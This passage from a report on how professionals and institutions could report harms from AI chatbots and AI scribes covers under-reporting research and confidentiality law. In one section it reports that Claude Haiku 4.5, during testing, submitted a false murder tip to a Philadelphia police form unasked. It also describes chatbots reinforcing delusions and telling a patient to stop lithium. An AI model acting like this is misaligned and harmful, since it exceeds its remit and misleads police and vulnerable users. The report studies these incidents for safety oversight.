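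If staff confirm that a report describes a real problem, they can turn it into a test for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its mental health tests around cases in which existing models weren't giving ideal replies. Professionals' reports could supply more such cases. But a test of single replies may miss harm that builds up over weeks. OpenAI has started to simulate longer conversations, which should help. Clinicians would also have to agree on the right answer, and refusing to answer may do harm too. If a chatbot won't discuss lithium's side effects, a patient with a bad tremor might stop taking the drug without advice from anyone.

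**The company can change the model or the product.** A new system prompt can be ready in hours. Retraining takes longer and can introduce new faults. Each change in the April GPT-4o update had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Sometimes it may be better to change the product around the model. For example, OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, which might help someone who isn't sleeping more than better-worded replies would.

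The company also has to check that a change works. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive safety notifications from ChatGPT, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found failures in these alerts. Professionals could help with this, because a school counsellor will sometimes know that a pupil was in danger and that nobody told the parents.

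Finally, the company should tell the therapist what it found. It can't discuss her client's account without permission, but it can say whether it reproduced the advice, found similar conversations or changed anything. It may also need to ask her for a missing detail that it can't use the report without, such as the date when the client stopped the lithium.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Sometimes an AI system affects an institution that doesn't know it has anything to report. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up tasks and perform them on random web pages. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the site's tip form as if it were a person who might know something about one of the murders.

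The website automatically marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude had sent it 81 days earlier. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that Anthropic hadn't noticed until 28 September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

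The spam filter kept a false lead from detectives, but it also meant that nobody at the police department asked who had sent the tip. Even a detective who had read it might not have recognised it as the work of an AI. Schools, courts and councils would have the same difficulty with the many forms and letters they receive from strangers. In such cases the company has to warn the institution, because only the company can recognise what its model did. An early warning system should therefore let companies send warnings to frontline staff as well as receive reports from them.

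A professional's report to a company could also end up in a spam folder. Automatic confirmation of receipt would be an easy way to find out whether it had.

### Matching chat logs with medical records

Some questions can only be answered by combining companies' records of conversations with clinics' medical histories. Researchers at UCSF, including Sarma and Pierre, planned a study with Stanford University to compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness to their medical histories and treatment records.

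The comparison could help with Sarma's question of whether heavy chatbot use is a cause or a symptom of illness. One of his patients takes many showers when becoming manic, and heavy chatbot use might likewise be a symptom. If dated medical notes show that a patient was ill before his chatbot use increased, the use is more likely to be a symptom. If the heavy use came first, the chatbot may have contributed to the illness, though the patient may have been ill before any doctor noticed.

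Sarma also hopes to find features of a chat log that predict a crisis. Companies could use them to decide when to restrict access to a chatbot or alert a child's parents. This would improve on OpenAI's method. Clinicians reviewed OpenAI's definitions of distress, but nobody linked the flagged conversations to what later happened to the users. The announcement gives the plan but no results. Warning signs found in patients under psychiatric care might produce many false alarms among ordinary users, so the researchers would have to test them on other groups.

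A company can learn from chat logs even without medical records. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of delusional users' conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs, including dangerous ones.

### Should professionals report to the company or to someone else?

The company is the best place to report a specific dangerous reply. It can find the conversation and fix the fault, while an independent body would have to ask the company to do both.

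However, the company has reasons to play down a report. By February 2026 a California court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. A company facing such lawsuits may be reluctant to put in writing that its product probably harmed someone. The company also decides how serious an incident is and how much to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal and doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police agreed that the effects had been limited but took the matter much more seriously than Anthropic did.

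An independent body can compare products from different companies and publish what a company might prefer to keep quiet. The AI Incident Database, for example, has an entry about Anthropic's lawyers, who filed expert testimony with citation errors that Claude had introduced. Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's work. Anthropic noticed the gap in its first search while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

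Szoke and colleagues also want independent monitoring, partly because users can get around a model's built-in safeguards. But their monitor ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, so if it checked ChatGPT, it might miss some of the same problems ChatGPT does. Outside monitors also depend on the company for logs and user numbers.

A body that could require companies to answer would combine most of the advantages. It could remove the details that identify the client from the therapist's report and send it to the company with a deadline. It could then ask other companies whether their chatbots give the same advice, and tell the therapist what it learned. Until such a body exists for general-purpose chatbots, a professional who sees one dangerous reply should probably tell the company first. If she suspects gradual harm across several clients, she should also report it elsewhere, because the company may find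 nothing wrong with any single conversation.

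## Why do so few professionals report, and what raises the number?

Doctors in many countries have had decades to get used to reporting suspected drug reactions, but they report very few. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported.

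In the middle half of the results, between 82% and 98% of cases went unreported. Thirty reports would represent about 170 cases at the lower rate and 1,500 at the higher one, so there is no standard factor for estimating how many people were harmed from the number of reports.

Doctors don't reliably report serious reactions either. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

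Later estimates are similar, with some exceptions. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and only 4% of them reached the national monitoring programme. But the review also describes an Australian centre where reports existed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Reporting rates can therefore be high, at least where specialists see an obvious and frightening illness.

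These percentages include reactions that doctors never recognised, as well as those they recognised but didn't report. Nobody has an equivalent figure for harm from AI, because nobody has counted the real cases.

### The reasons doctors give

In 1976 William Inman, who had helped build the Yellow Card scheme, proposed a list of reasons why doctors don't report, known as the "seven deadly sins". Other researchers have since reworded and extended it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses the longer list to sort the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries. The last column gives the average share of respondents who named each reason, in the studies where it came up.

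| Reason | What it means | Studies that found it | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report, how or where | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | No time, no interest, or putting it off | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that drugs on the market are safe and their serious effects already known | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
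| Insecurity | Believing it is nearly impossible to be sure the drug was to blame | 34% | 34% |
| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Legal worries | Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing after earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

García-Abeijon and colleagues rank the reasons for not reporting mainly by how many studies found them, which partly depends on what researchers thought to ask. A missing form and a lack of feedback rank low on this measure, but in the studies that found them, respondents named a missing form about as often as ignorance, and a lack of feedback about as often as complacency.

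Surveys like these also can't explain reports that were missed because a doctor didn't recognise the reaction, since she doesn't know there was anything to report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health professionals. Of the 55 who had never filed a report, 78% said they would have reported a reaction if they had noticed one. Of the 77 who had reported before, only 51% said they always did so. The people who had never reported probably see reactions without recognising them, while the experienced reporters know how many they have let pass. This is more likely than the first group being more conscientious.

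### What British professionals said about mental health apps

The closest study of these problems for digital products is Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), *Digital Mental Health Technology*, which the research firm Woodnewton carried out for the MHRA. Most of its 200 participants were adults who used mental health apps or might use them, and 39 were teenagers. The other 30 were professionals, whom the researchers interviewed at length: ten social workers, three GPs, three mental health nurses, eight therapists and other mental health specialists, and six school staff.

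The products included apps that track moods, teach exercises for better sleep or offer self-diagnosis tests. They were not mainly general-purpose chatbots, although a psychiatrist mentioned children "using ChatGPT to create a friend".

Without prompting, none of the 200 participants thought of Yellow Card as a place to report harm from such products. Most of the professionals said they would tell a colleague or a manager.

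Humphreys and colleagues divide reporting into four steps. A person has to know that the product can do harm, recognise that it may have harmed someone, know where to report it, and feel confident and motivated enough to do so.

Many of the professionals had not considered that an app could cause harm. "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems," said one GP. They worried much more about social media, and several expected people to stop using an app that upset them. The teenagers' experience of social media suggests otherwise. Many had been harmed online, but most of these had kept the apps, and several who deleted one had later reinstalled it. People who are attached to a chatbot may well do the same.

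At the second step, users thought it would be very hard to notice harm in themselves and trusted health professionals to notice it, while the professionals trusted users to stop using the app. Users also said they would mainly tell a professional about a bad experience if that professional had recommended the app and was still treating them. This is a bad sign for the reporting of chatbot harms, because most people start using a chatbot without asking their doctor.

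Interviewees got better at recognizing risks during the interviews. One GP regularly recommended an app in which patients store happy memories to help them resist thoughts of suicide. After talking about risk for a while, he remembered a former patient who would probably have filled it with unhappy memories. He already knew both the app and the patient, but nobody had asked him a question that led him to connect the two.

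At **the third step**, knowledge of the official system matters. Most of the health professionals knew Yellow Card, and some had used it for medicines, but they didn't see it as an obvious place to report an app. Most of the social workers and school staff had never heard of it. One GP wondered whether there was a digital adviser somewhere and expected he and his colleagues would "have a confused discussion".

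Most professionals felt that having a clear way to raise concerns within their team was enough, even if the only result was that their own organisation stopped using the app. A psychological wellbeing practitioner described a girl who used an app to count her days without self-harm. The app also had chat rooms where people posted images of self-harm, so the practitioner suggested that the girl delete it. This was good care for her, but it didn't help the other people in the chat rooms.

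Time was the main obstacle at the last step. "Do I have time to start emailing a company about an app? No," another wellbeing practitioner said, though she felt she ought to. A nurse thought people would give up as soon as they had to go elsewhere to report. The reporter also gains nothing personally, since a Yellow Card brings no treatment, compensation or apology. Fear of breaching confidentiality or being blamed may stop some who get this far.

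Thirty interviews are too few to measure how the professions differ, but they suggest where reporting fails. A GP may know Yellow Card well and still never suspect an app of causing harm. Mental health nurses are more alert, and one warned that an app could feed a psychotic patient's delusions, but they are short of time and think of Yellow Card as a scheme for medicines. Social workers mostly don't know the scheme exists. School staff know how to report a child in danger, so they will probably report the child's situation, but the name of the product may be left out. Lawyers, who weren't in the study, can easily recognise an invented citation but have no obvious place to report bad advice a chatbot gave a client.

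The pattern would probably differ for general-purpose chatbots. After all the press coverage, fewer professionals can be unaware that chatbots might do harm, and nearly all the American psychologists surveyed in April 2026 thought they might. But the third step is harder than it is for apps, because the right channel may not exist.

### When the regulator asked for reports about AI scribes

In 2025 the MHRA strongly encouraged health professionals to report every suspected adverse incident with AI tools, including suspected inaccuracies, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. It warned GP practices about made-up content in transcripts and summaries. The agency had searched its database for reports about AI scribes and found none.

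This does not show that AI scribes made no mistakes. The Royal College of General Practitioners told Pulse that it knew scribes could invent details and misread the nuances of a conversation.

Dylan Summers, a GP, replied under the article that the request seemed odd. He assumed a scribe's notes were a first draft for the doctor to check. He wouldn't report himself for a mistake he noticed in his own first draft, so he asked why he should report the AI.

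His objection is sound as far as workload goes. In a mock consultation described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a doctor suggested a thumb splint, then changed her mind and chose a wrist brace, but the scribe's note recorded that she had applied the splint. If a doctor corrects such a note before saving it, the patient is in no danger, and filling in a form about the error would take longer than correcting it. The MHRA's definition of an incident also requires an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or affected someone's diagnosis or treatment.

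But the comparison with a doctor's own mistakes is limited, because a fault in an AI scribe may recur in every practice that uses it, including those where a tired doctor doesn't read the draft. A corrected error is a near miss, and the number of near misses is useful even if no single one deserves a report. The software could count corrections automatically, and doctors could report only the errors that were dangerous or that they missed at first.

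The request had little effect. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers, found that Yellow Card had received five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the start of May 2026. The reports concerned incorrect information, problems with saving files, and patients' consent. Experts told the journal they would have expected more, given how widely GPs already used the tools.

One reason for the low number of reports was that the Yellow Card website didn't recognise most suppliers of AI scribes. HSJ looked up the 23 suppliers registered with NHS England and found only three. A doctor with a complaint about one of the other 20 had to fill in a separate form. The MHRA added the missing suppliers after HSJ asked about them.

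Meanwhile, patients were finding errors. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a warning in August from Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients. A scribe had dropped the word "null" from one patient's test result, so the patient was wrongly told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Clinicians had checked these notes and missed the errors, so the notes were no longer drafts by any definition. Healthwatch's examples don't give an error rate, but they suggest that five reports in a year is a very small share of the total errors.

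By then the MHRA's July 2026 guidance had taken most scribe errors out of Yellow Card's scope. A GP following the news would have heard in 2025 that she should use only registered devices and report every inaccuracy, and a year later that many ordinary scribes weren't devices. On the day the guidance came out, the MHRA and NHS England wrote to hospital trusts and regional health boards. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) tells boards to make sure that incident reporting arrangements "are clear and understood", which leaves each organisation to do this itself.

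*The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, from the safety investigator HSSIB, mentions signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents aren't yet mature enough to identify new risks reliably. HSSIB expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

### What raises the number of reports

Training has the best evidence for increasing reporting. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite several studies in which workshops or lectures led health professionals to report more drug reactions. Adolfo Figueiras, who co-wrote the review, also led a randomised trial among doctors in northern Portugal, published in 2006. Doctors in areas that received educational visits sent about ten times as many reports as those in other areas, including more reports of serious and previously unknown reactions.

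The effect fades, however. In the Portuguese trial it was strongest in the first four months, and García-Abeijon and colleagues found the same decline in other studies. They recommend repeating the training regularly and adding new information each time. Training about AI would need regular updates anyway, because a session from early 2025 would now describe chatbots that have largely disappeared.

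Putting a form in the software doctors already use should help those who don't report because of lethargy or because they don't have a form. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Yellow Card Scheme*, almost all GP record systems in the UK now include Yellow Card reporting. The five scribe reports suggest that convenience isn't enough, because a GP still has to think of an inaccurate note as something to report, and the scheme has to recognise the product. Teachers would need a form in the school's safeguarding system, and social workers would need one in the council's case files.

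Prompts help earlier, when a professional has yet to recognise a harm. A clinic could add one question about chatbot use to its standard assessment, and a second for patients who say yes. Clinicians' notes in the Danish study rarely mentioned chatbots, so even a crude question would probably reveal far more use. García-Abeijon and colleagues suggest trying nudges, small changes to how a choice is presented, which have improved health professionals' behaviour in other fields. But a prompt at every appointment would soon annoy clinicians, and they would learn to click past it.

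**Feedback** takes little effort to give but is often missing. When Humphreys and colleagues showed participants the Yellow Card website, one compared it to "a black box" and asked whether anyone replied. Several professionals also wanted alerts about new risks, and some thought an official NHS email would have the most effect. If an alert credited the reports behind it, reporters would see that one case can matter, and everyone else would learn what to look for.

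Payment also raises reporting, at least in hospitals. Onakpoya and colleagues cite studies in which financial incentives, education or both increased reporting by clinicians there. A fee for each report about an AI scribe would be a bad idea, because a doctor could collect it several times a day by reporting misspelt names. Paying sentinel sites for their time, whether or not they find any cases, would make more sense.

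A legal duty could help people who don't think reporting is their job. In 12 of the 65 studies, about a fifth of respondents on average gave that as a reason for not reporting. But a duty can't make a doctor recognise a case, and it needs a clear trigger. It would be fairly easy to require a hospital to report that a patient got the wrong drug because of an AI scribe's error. A duty to report every patient whose illness a chatbot might have worsened would be nearly impossible to enforce, and cautious professionals might report anyone who mentioned ChatGPT.

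Since most of the professionals in the Woodnewton study would tell a colleague, the most promising change may be to make sure that the colleague passes the concern on. Schools in England already have a designated safeguarding lead. According to Pulse, official advice was that GP practices should appoint a clinical safety officer with two days' training before they use an AI scribe. One such person in each school, clinic or council team could learn the reporting channels and fill in the forms. The others would only have to tell that person. Nobody has tested this for harms from AI, but it would be easy to try in some teams and not others.

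### What the extra reports are worth

The main benefit of more reports is that investigations start sooner. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 cases of a new kind of harm each year, and investigators start work once they have five similar reports. If professionals report 6% of cases, the fifth report arrives after about ten months. If they report 12%, it arrives after about five months, and about 40 fewer people are harmed before the investigation begins. Onakpoya and colleagues also warn that under-reporting could delay decisions to withdraw a drug.

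The hundredth report of a well-known harm is much less useful than the first, unless it contains a new detail such as a chat log or a different product. A campaign that increases reporting in only one profession can distort comparisons between products, so whoever runs the system should record the dates of training sessions and new prompts along with the reports.

### Too many reports

The MHRA might have received more reports than it could handle if GPs had not ignored its request. Suppose AI scribes draft a million notes a month, and doctors correct a real error in 1% of them. If doctors reported every error, the agency would receive 120,000 reports a year about scribes alone. Its Yellow Card scheme took sixty years to collect its first million reports of all kinds.

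Reports could also become automatic. Many participants in the Woodnewton study wanted apps to check on users regularly, collect praise and complaints in one place, and watch for worrying patterns of use. If every such warning went to a regulator, staff would have to read many about harmless behaviour, such as someone no longer using a meditation app. The participants suggested a better system, in which the developer receives the feedback first and the app offers a link to Yellow Card after a strongly negative answer.

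AI-written reports are a harder problem. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to write a convincing case report, and an AI agent can send one without being asked, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did to the Philadelphia police. Good writing is no longer even weak evidence that a reporter took some trouble. The system can ask reporters to confirm who they are and how they know what happened, and staff can then contact those who sent the most serious reports.

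Sorting can start on the form. To reduce the need for follow-up, the MHRA has added questions that appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant, according to Parallel Parliament's *Heart Diseases*. The first question on a form about a scribe could be whether the error reached the patient's record. If not, the reporter could choose the type of error from a list and finish in ten seconds, and the system would only count the report. If the error did reach the record, the reporter would give the details an investigator needs.

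Software can group duplicates and put reports of deaths, hospital admissions and children at risk first, but it will be least reliable for harms that nobody has described before. So staff also need to read a random sample of the low-priority reports. If they read 300 out of 10,000 and find nothing serious, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% are serious. That could still mean 100 missed cases, so the sample should be larger if a single case might matter. Someone with long experience of the relevant profession should read the sample, because a teacher may notice something odd in a report from a school that a software engineer would miss.

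## What may a professional disclose?

Professionals often learn about harm from an AI product because a patient, pupil or client confided in them. Confidentiality rules still allow them to tell certain parties, such as child protection agencies, courts and the makers of medicines. These parties rarely include companies that sell general-purpose chatbots, partly because most of the rules are older than the products.

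Disclosure is easier when the workplace has bought the tool. The supplier of an AI scribe already handles confidential records under a contract, as a "business associate" in American health law or a "processor" in British and EU data protection law. Staff can usually show the supplier a faulty note through their employer, if the contract covers fixing errors. A clinic has no such contract with OpenAI for a patient's personal account.

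### Doctors and therapists

In the US, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bars doctors from disclosing identifiable health information without the patient's written authorisation, unless an exception applies. The most important exception for reporting is the public health exception in section 164.512(b) of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*). It lets a doctor report to a public health authority with legal power to collect information for preventing disease, injury or disability. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health* lists state and local health departments and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as examples. The doctor may also report to a company, but only about an FDA-regulated product for which that company is responsible.

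A doctor doesn't have to prove that a product caused a harm before reporting it. According to HHS's *Is a covered entity permitted to disclose protected health information*, a suspected link is enough, because doctors seldom know the cause when they report.

The exception covers FDA-regulated products because their makers must pass serious reports on to the FDA, which HHS considers essential to the agency's mission. OpenAI has no such duty for ChatGPT and isn't a public health authority. So a psychiatrist may send a patient's details to the maker of a faulty heart monitor but has no clear right to send them to OpenAI. If Martin and Peile are right that ChatGPT Health is legally a medical device, the exception would cover reports about it, but their view is disputed, and a doctor who relied on it would be risking her patient's privacy.

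Disclosure to public bodies is more likely to be allowed. A state health department with the power to track injuries could probably accept identifiable reports about chatbots today. It is less clear that the FTC could, since its job is to protect consumers. Even to a permitted recipient, a doctor should normally send only the minimum necessary information. HIPAA also gives extra protection to counselling notes that a therapist keeps apart from the main record. The therapist needs the patient's authorisation to use them even for a public health report, and they may be the only notes that describe what the chatbot wrote.

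A different exception lets a doctor disclose information to anyone reasonably able to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. If a patient says a chatbot is helping him plan to kill his neighbour, the doctor could warn the police, the neighbour and arguably the chatbot company. She would struggle to use this exception for a patient who has recovered, even if his chat log could help the company protect other people.

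British doctors must satisfy both data protection law and an older common-law duty of confidence. The rules are clearest for medical devices. The General Medical Council regulates British doctors, and its *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* requires them to report device incidents to a national body and, if practicable, to anonymise or code the information or seek consent. The *Privacy Policy* (2023) of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gives Article 9(2)(i) of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on public health, as the legal basis for handling health data in Yellow Card reports. The MHRA sends device reports to the manufacturer, but includes the reporter's contact details only with the reporter's consent.

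There is no equivalent channel for a general-purpose chatbot outside the device rules. Medical Protection's summary, *New GMC Confidentiality guidance*, says doctors should ask for consent before disclosing identifiable information about an incident, unless the law requires disclosure, the public interest justifies it, or asking isn't appropriate or practicable. The public interest test is hard to meet when only the patient is in danger. An endnote in the General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* allows disclosure in very exceptional circumstances, to prevent a serious crime such as murder or serious assault. The doctor would need clear evidence of an imminent risk of serious harm and have no less intrusive way to prevent it. The Council describes even this exception as an uncertain area of law.

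The EU's Article 9(2)(i) is similar. It gives the safety of medicines and medical devices as an example of public health, and it requires a basis in EU or national law. National secrecy laws also apply. In Germany, a doctor, psychologist, lawyer or state-recognised social worker who reveals a client's secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year.

### Teachers

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main American law on student records, covers records that relate directly to a student and that a school, or someone acting for it, maintains (eCFR's *What definitions apply to these regulations?*). It does not protect everything a teacher knows, and she may disclose what she saw or overheard herself, according to the US Department of Education's *Does FERPA permit school officials to release information that they personally observed*.

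Oddly, a teacher who hears a 15-year-old talk about her AI boyfriend and sees her asleep in every morning lesson could tell the chatbot company without breaking FERPA, but a counsellor who had only read the same facts in the girl's file could not. State law, an employment contract or ordinary tact may still stop the teacher. Conversations on a chatbot account that the school provides are probably education records if the supplier stores them on the school's behalf.

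Schools may also disclose records in an emergency. Under the rule in Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a school that finds an "articulable and significant threat" to anyone's health or safety may inform any person who needs the information to protect them. That might include a company, for example if the school has to identify a pupil to get a sexual deepfake of her removed from a website. The Department of Education made this exception easier to use in Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) by dropping a requirement to interpret it strictly. But US Department of Education's *When is it permissible to utilize FERPA's health or safety emergency exception* still limits disclosure to the period of an actual, impending or imminent emergency. A school that realises in June that six pupils who used a chatbot heavily got worse over the spring couldn't use the exception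 to send their files to the chatbot's company.

Unless an exception applies, the school needs written consent from a parent, or from the student if she is 18 or at college. Asking the parents of a 16-year-old would mean telling them about the AI boyfriend, which she may have begged the teacher not to do.

Safeguarding duties require teachers to share information with the authorities, but don't require them to tell the company that made an AI product. In nearly every US state, teachers must report suspected child abuse to a child protection agency or the police. Under statutory guidance in England, school staff should act on concerns about a child, normally through the safeguarding lead, and data protection law doesn't prevent them from sharing what others need to keep the child safe. Many US definitions of abuse require an act or failure to act by a parent or carer, so teachers may have no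 duty to report a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

A teacher should never attach a sexual deepfake of a pupil to a report about an app, because copying or passing on such an image is generally illegal in both countries, even for a good reason. She can describe the image and let the police deal with the file.

### Social workers

American social workers also have to report suspected child abuse in nearly every state, and their professional code of ethics allows them to break confidentiality to prevent serious, foreseeable and imminent harm. The law restricts access to the child protection files that result from abuse reports much more tightly than access to most government records. To receive certain federal funds, a state must keep these files confidential and share them only with a short list of recipients, such as courts and other government bodies. States can add recipients by statute,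 so a legislature could open the files to a body that studies harm from AI.

In England the council is legally responsible for the case file and decides who may see it. If a social worker finds that an AI scribe's note wrongly says a parent has suicidal thoughts, she can ask the council to show the supplier the note and the recording. She can't send the note to a national database herself, or to a friend at another council who suspects the same fault. But she could probably tell the friend that the scribe had recorded "dead on my feet" as a suicide risk, since so many parents say this that it wouldn't identify the family.

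A case file usually contains information about more than one person. A mother's file may include her son's diagnosis, her former partner's convictions and the name of the neighbour who first rang the council. Her consent doesn't cover these details, so the council would have to remove them before sharing the file, even if she were eager to help.

### Lawyers

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality is the hardest to fit with reporting. It covers far more than privilege, which only keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer out of evidence. Most US states base their rules on the American Bar Association's model rule 1.6, which forbids a lawyer to reveal any information relating to a client's representation, whatever its source, without the client's informed consent. A lawyer may still disclose what she needs to in doing the client's work. In a 2018 opinion on blogging, the Association applied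 the rule even to information in public court records. Solicitors in England and Wales must also keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure.

The exceptions in the American rule are narrow. A lawyer may disclose what she reasonably believes is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, which might apply if a client told her that a chatbot was encouraging him to kill himself. No exception covers a client who accepted a bad divorce settlement because a chatbot called it generous, because the exceptions for financial harm concern only crimes and frauds that clients commit with the help of the lawyer's services.

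A lawyer may speak about a client's case in general terms if her audience is not reasonably likely to work out who the client is. In 2024 the American Bar Association applied this test to questions that lawyers post on email discussion lists. For example, a lawyer could probably warn colleagues that a chatbot had told a divorcing client that pensions never count as shared property, but she would identify the client if she added that he owned the only bakery in a certain village.

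Faults in a legal research tool are easier to report. If the tool invents a precedent, the lawyer can often reproduce the error with a question unrelated to her client and send that example to the supplier.

### Why removing names may not be enough

HIPAA doesn't restrict health information that no longer identifies anyone. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives two ways to de-identify it. An expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. Alternatively, the doctor can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, account numbers, web addresses, nearly all places smaller than a state, and all dates except years. With this second method, she must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.

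Removing everything on this list makes a report about a chatbot much less useful. The doctor has to delete the link to a shared conversation and the date that would show which version of the model wrote the reply. She can probably keep an interval such as "17 days later", because it doesn't contain a date.

A patient may still be identifiable without her name. Suppose a state has 35,000 women aged 34, of whom 40 entered hospital with mania in 2026. If only one of them believed that ChatGPT was her dead brother, these details together would identify her. The woman in the UCSF case report was recognisable in *The New York Times* for the same reason. HHS gives the similar example of a patient who made the news by giving birth to an unusually large number of children at once. It also warns that a doctor's written account of a patient's history and lifestyle may provide enough context to identify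 her.

If a doctor's report quotes a striking reply from a chatbot, the AI company may be able to find the patient's account by searching its logs for the sentence. Under HHS's guidance, information isn't de-identified if the doctor knows that the recipient has a readily available means of identifying the patient. So including a quotation to help the company find the conversation probably makes the whole report identifiable. The same quotation might be acceptable in a report to a university that has no access to the logs. Similarly, the EU's highest court held in 2025 that coded data need not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the person.

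FERPA has a similar rule for schools. Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets schools release student records without consent once they have removed all identifying information. That includes anything that would let a reasonable person in the school community who has no personal knowledge of the incident recognise the student. It also includes any information requested by someone who the school believes already knows which student it concerns. If a company has found the pupil's account and asks the school for her records, this rule does not let the school release them, even with her name removed.

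Scrambling an email address before a clinic sends it to the company doesn't solve the problem either. A hash function turns an address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse, but the company could apply the same function to all its users' addresses and look for a match. HHS counts a code made this way as an identifier unless the method includes a secret key.

Chat logs also expose people who never used the chatbot. A patient who talks to it every night for months may describe her sister's abortion, her manager's drinking and a friend's affair. HIPAA's list covers the identifiers of relatives, employers and household members, but not friends. In Britain and the EU, all these people have rights over information about themselves, and the patient can't waive those rights for them.

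### One case written three ways

The client in these examples is imaginary.

| Version | Text of the report | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable report | Maria Keller, born 9 February 1992, of Boulder, Colorado, stopped lithium on 3 May 2026 after ChatGPT told her it was "muting her gift". She entered hospital with mania on 20 May. The email address for her account is below. | Little, except the rest of the conversation |
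| De-identified report | A woman of 34 in Colorado stopped lithium in 2026 after ChatGPT, acting as a spiritual guide, encouraged her to. She entered hospital with mania 17 days later. | The conversation, the dates that would show the model version, and an easy way to spot a second report about her |
| Bare count | Colorado, 2026: one patient stopped a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice and entered hospital. | The product, the medicine, the timing, other explanations and any way to ask for more |

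OpenAI could probably find Maria's conversation from the identifiable report, but her doctor would need her authorisation to send it to OpenAI. The de-identified report is enough to start a search for similar cases. If nine doctors sent one like it, OpenAI could search for conversations containing advice to stop lithium without knowing who the patients were. Counts alone can show a trend if everyone uses the same case definition, but 40 cases might be 40 patients, or 20 patients whose psychiatrist and GP each sent a report.

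A code would make the de-identified report much more useful. HIPAA lets a clinic label a case with a code that isn't derived from information about the patient, as long as the clinic keeps the key to itself. The MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction* similarly invites reporters to use any number that identifies the patient to them but not to the MHRA. An investigator can then ask a nurse whether case 417 had ever stopped lithium before, without learning who the patient is.

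If the dates matter, a hospital can share what HIPAA calls a *limited data set* for research or public health. This may include exact dates and the patient's town, but not names, account numbers or web addresses. The recipient has to sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. A university could easily agree to that, but an AI company that signed it couldn't search for Maria's conversation.

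### Getting the chat log to an investigator

The simplest solution is to ask the patient. With written authorisation, an American doctor can send the report and the chat log to any company it names. But a man who thinks that ChatGPT is the only one who understands him may well refuse, and someone who is acutely psychotic may be unable to give valid consent. In these cases, the doctor can send a coded report straight away and ask again when the patient is better. For example, the London patient whom Shah and Morrin treated gave them a transcript later. A collection that depends on consent will still contain too many people who have recovered and are angry with the company.

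Patients can also share their logs themselves, since HIPAA binds doctors and hospitals but not patients. Suppose Maria's clinic gives her a random reference number. She sends her log to an independent body under that number, and her doctor, with her consent, does the same with her medical history. The body can then compare the two without the company ever receiving her medical history. Maria should be able to remove passages about other people, but the gaps should be visible so that nobody mistakes an edited log for a complete one. This is a lot to ask of a patient, so it is best kept for serious cases.

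A trusted intermediary would require less of her. It could receive identifiable reports from doctors and ask the company questions that name nobody, such as how often ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking lithium in the first week of May. American doctors may not need a new federal law for this. HHS says an organisation under contract to a public health agency can count as a public health authority. A state health department with the power to collect such reports could therefore hire a university to run the service. Doctors could then send it cases without the patient's authorisation, unless state law is stricter.

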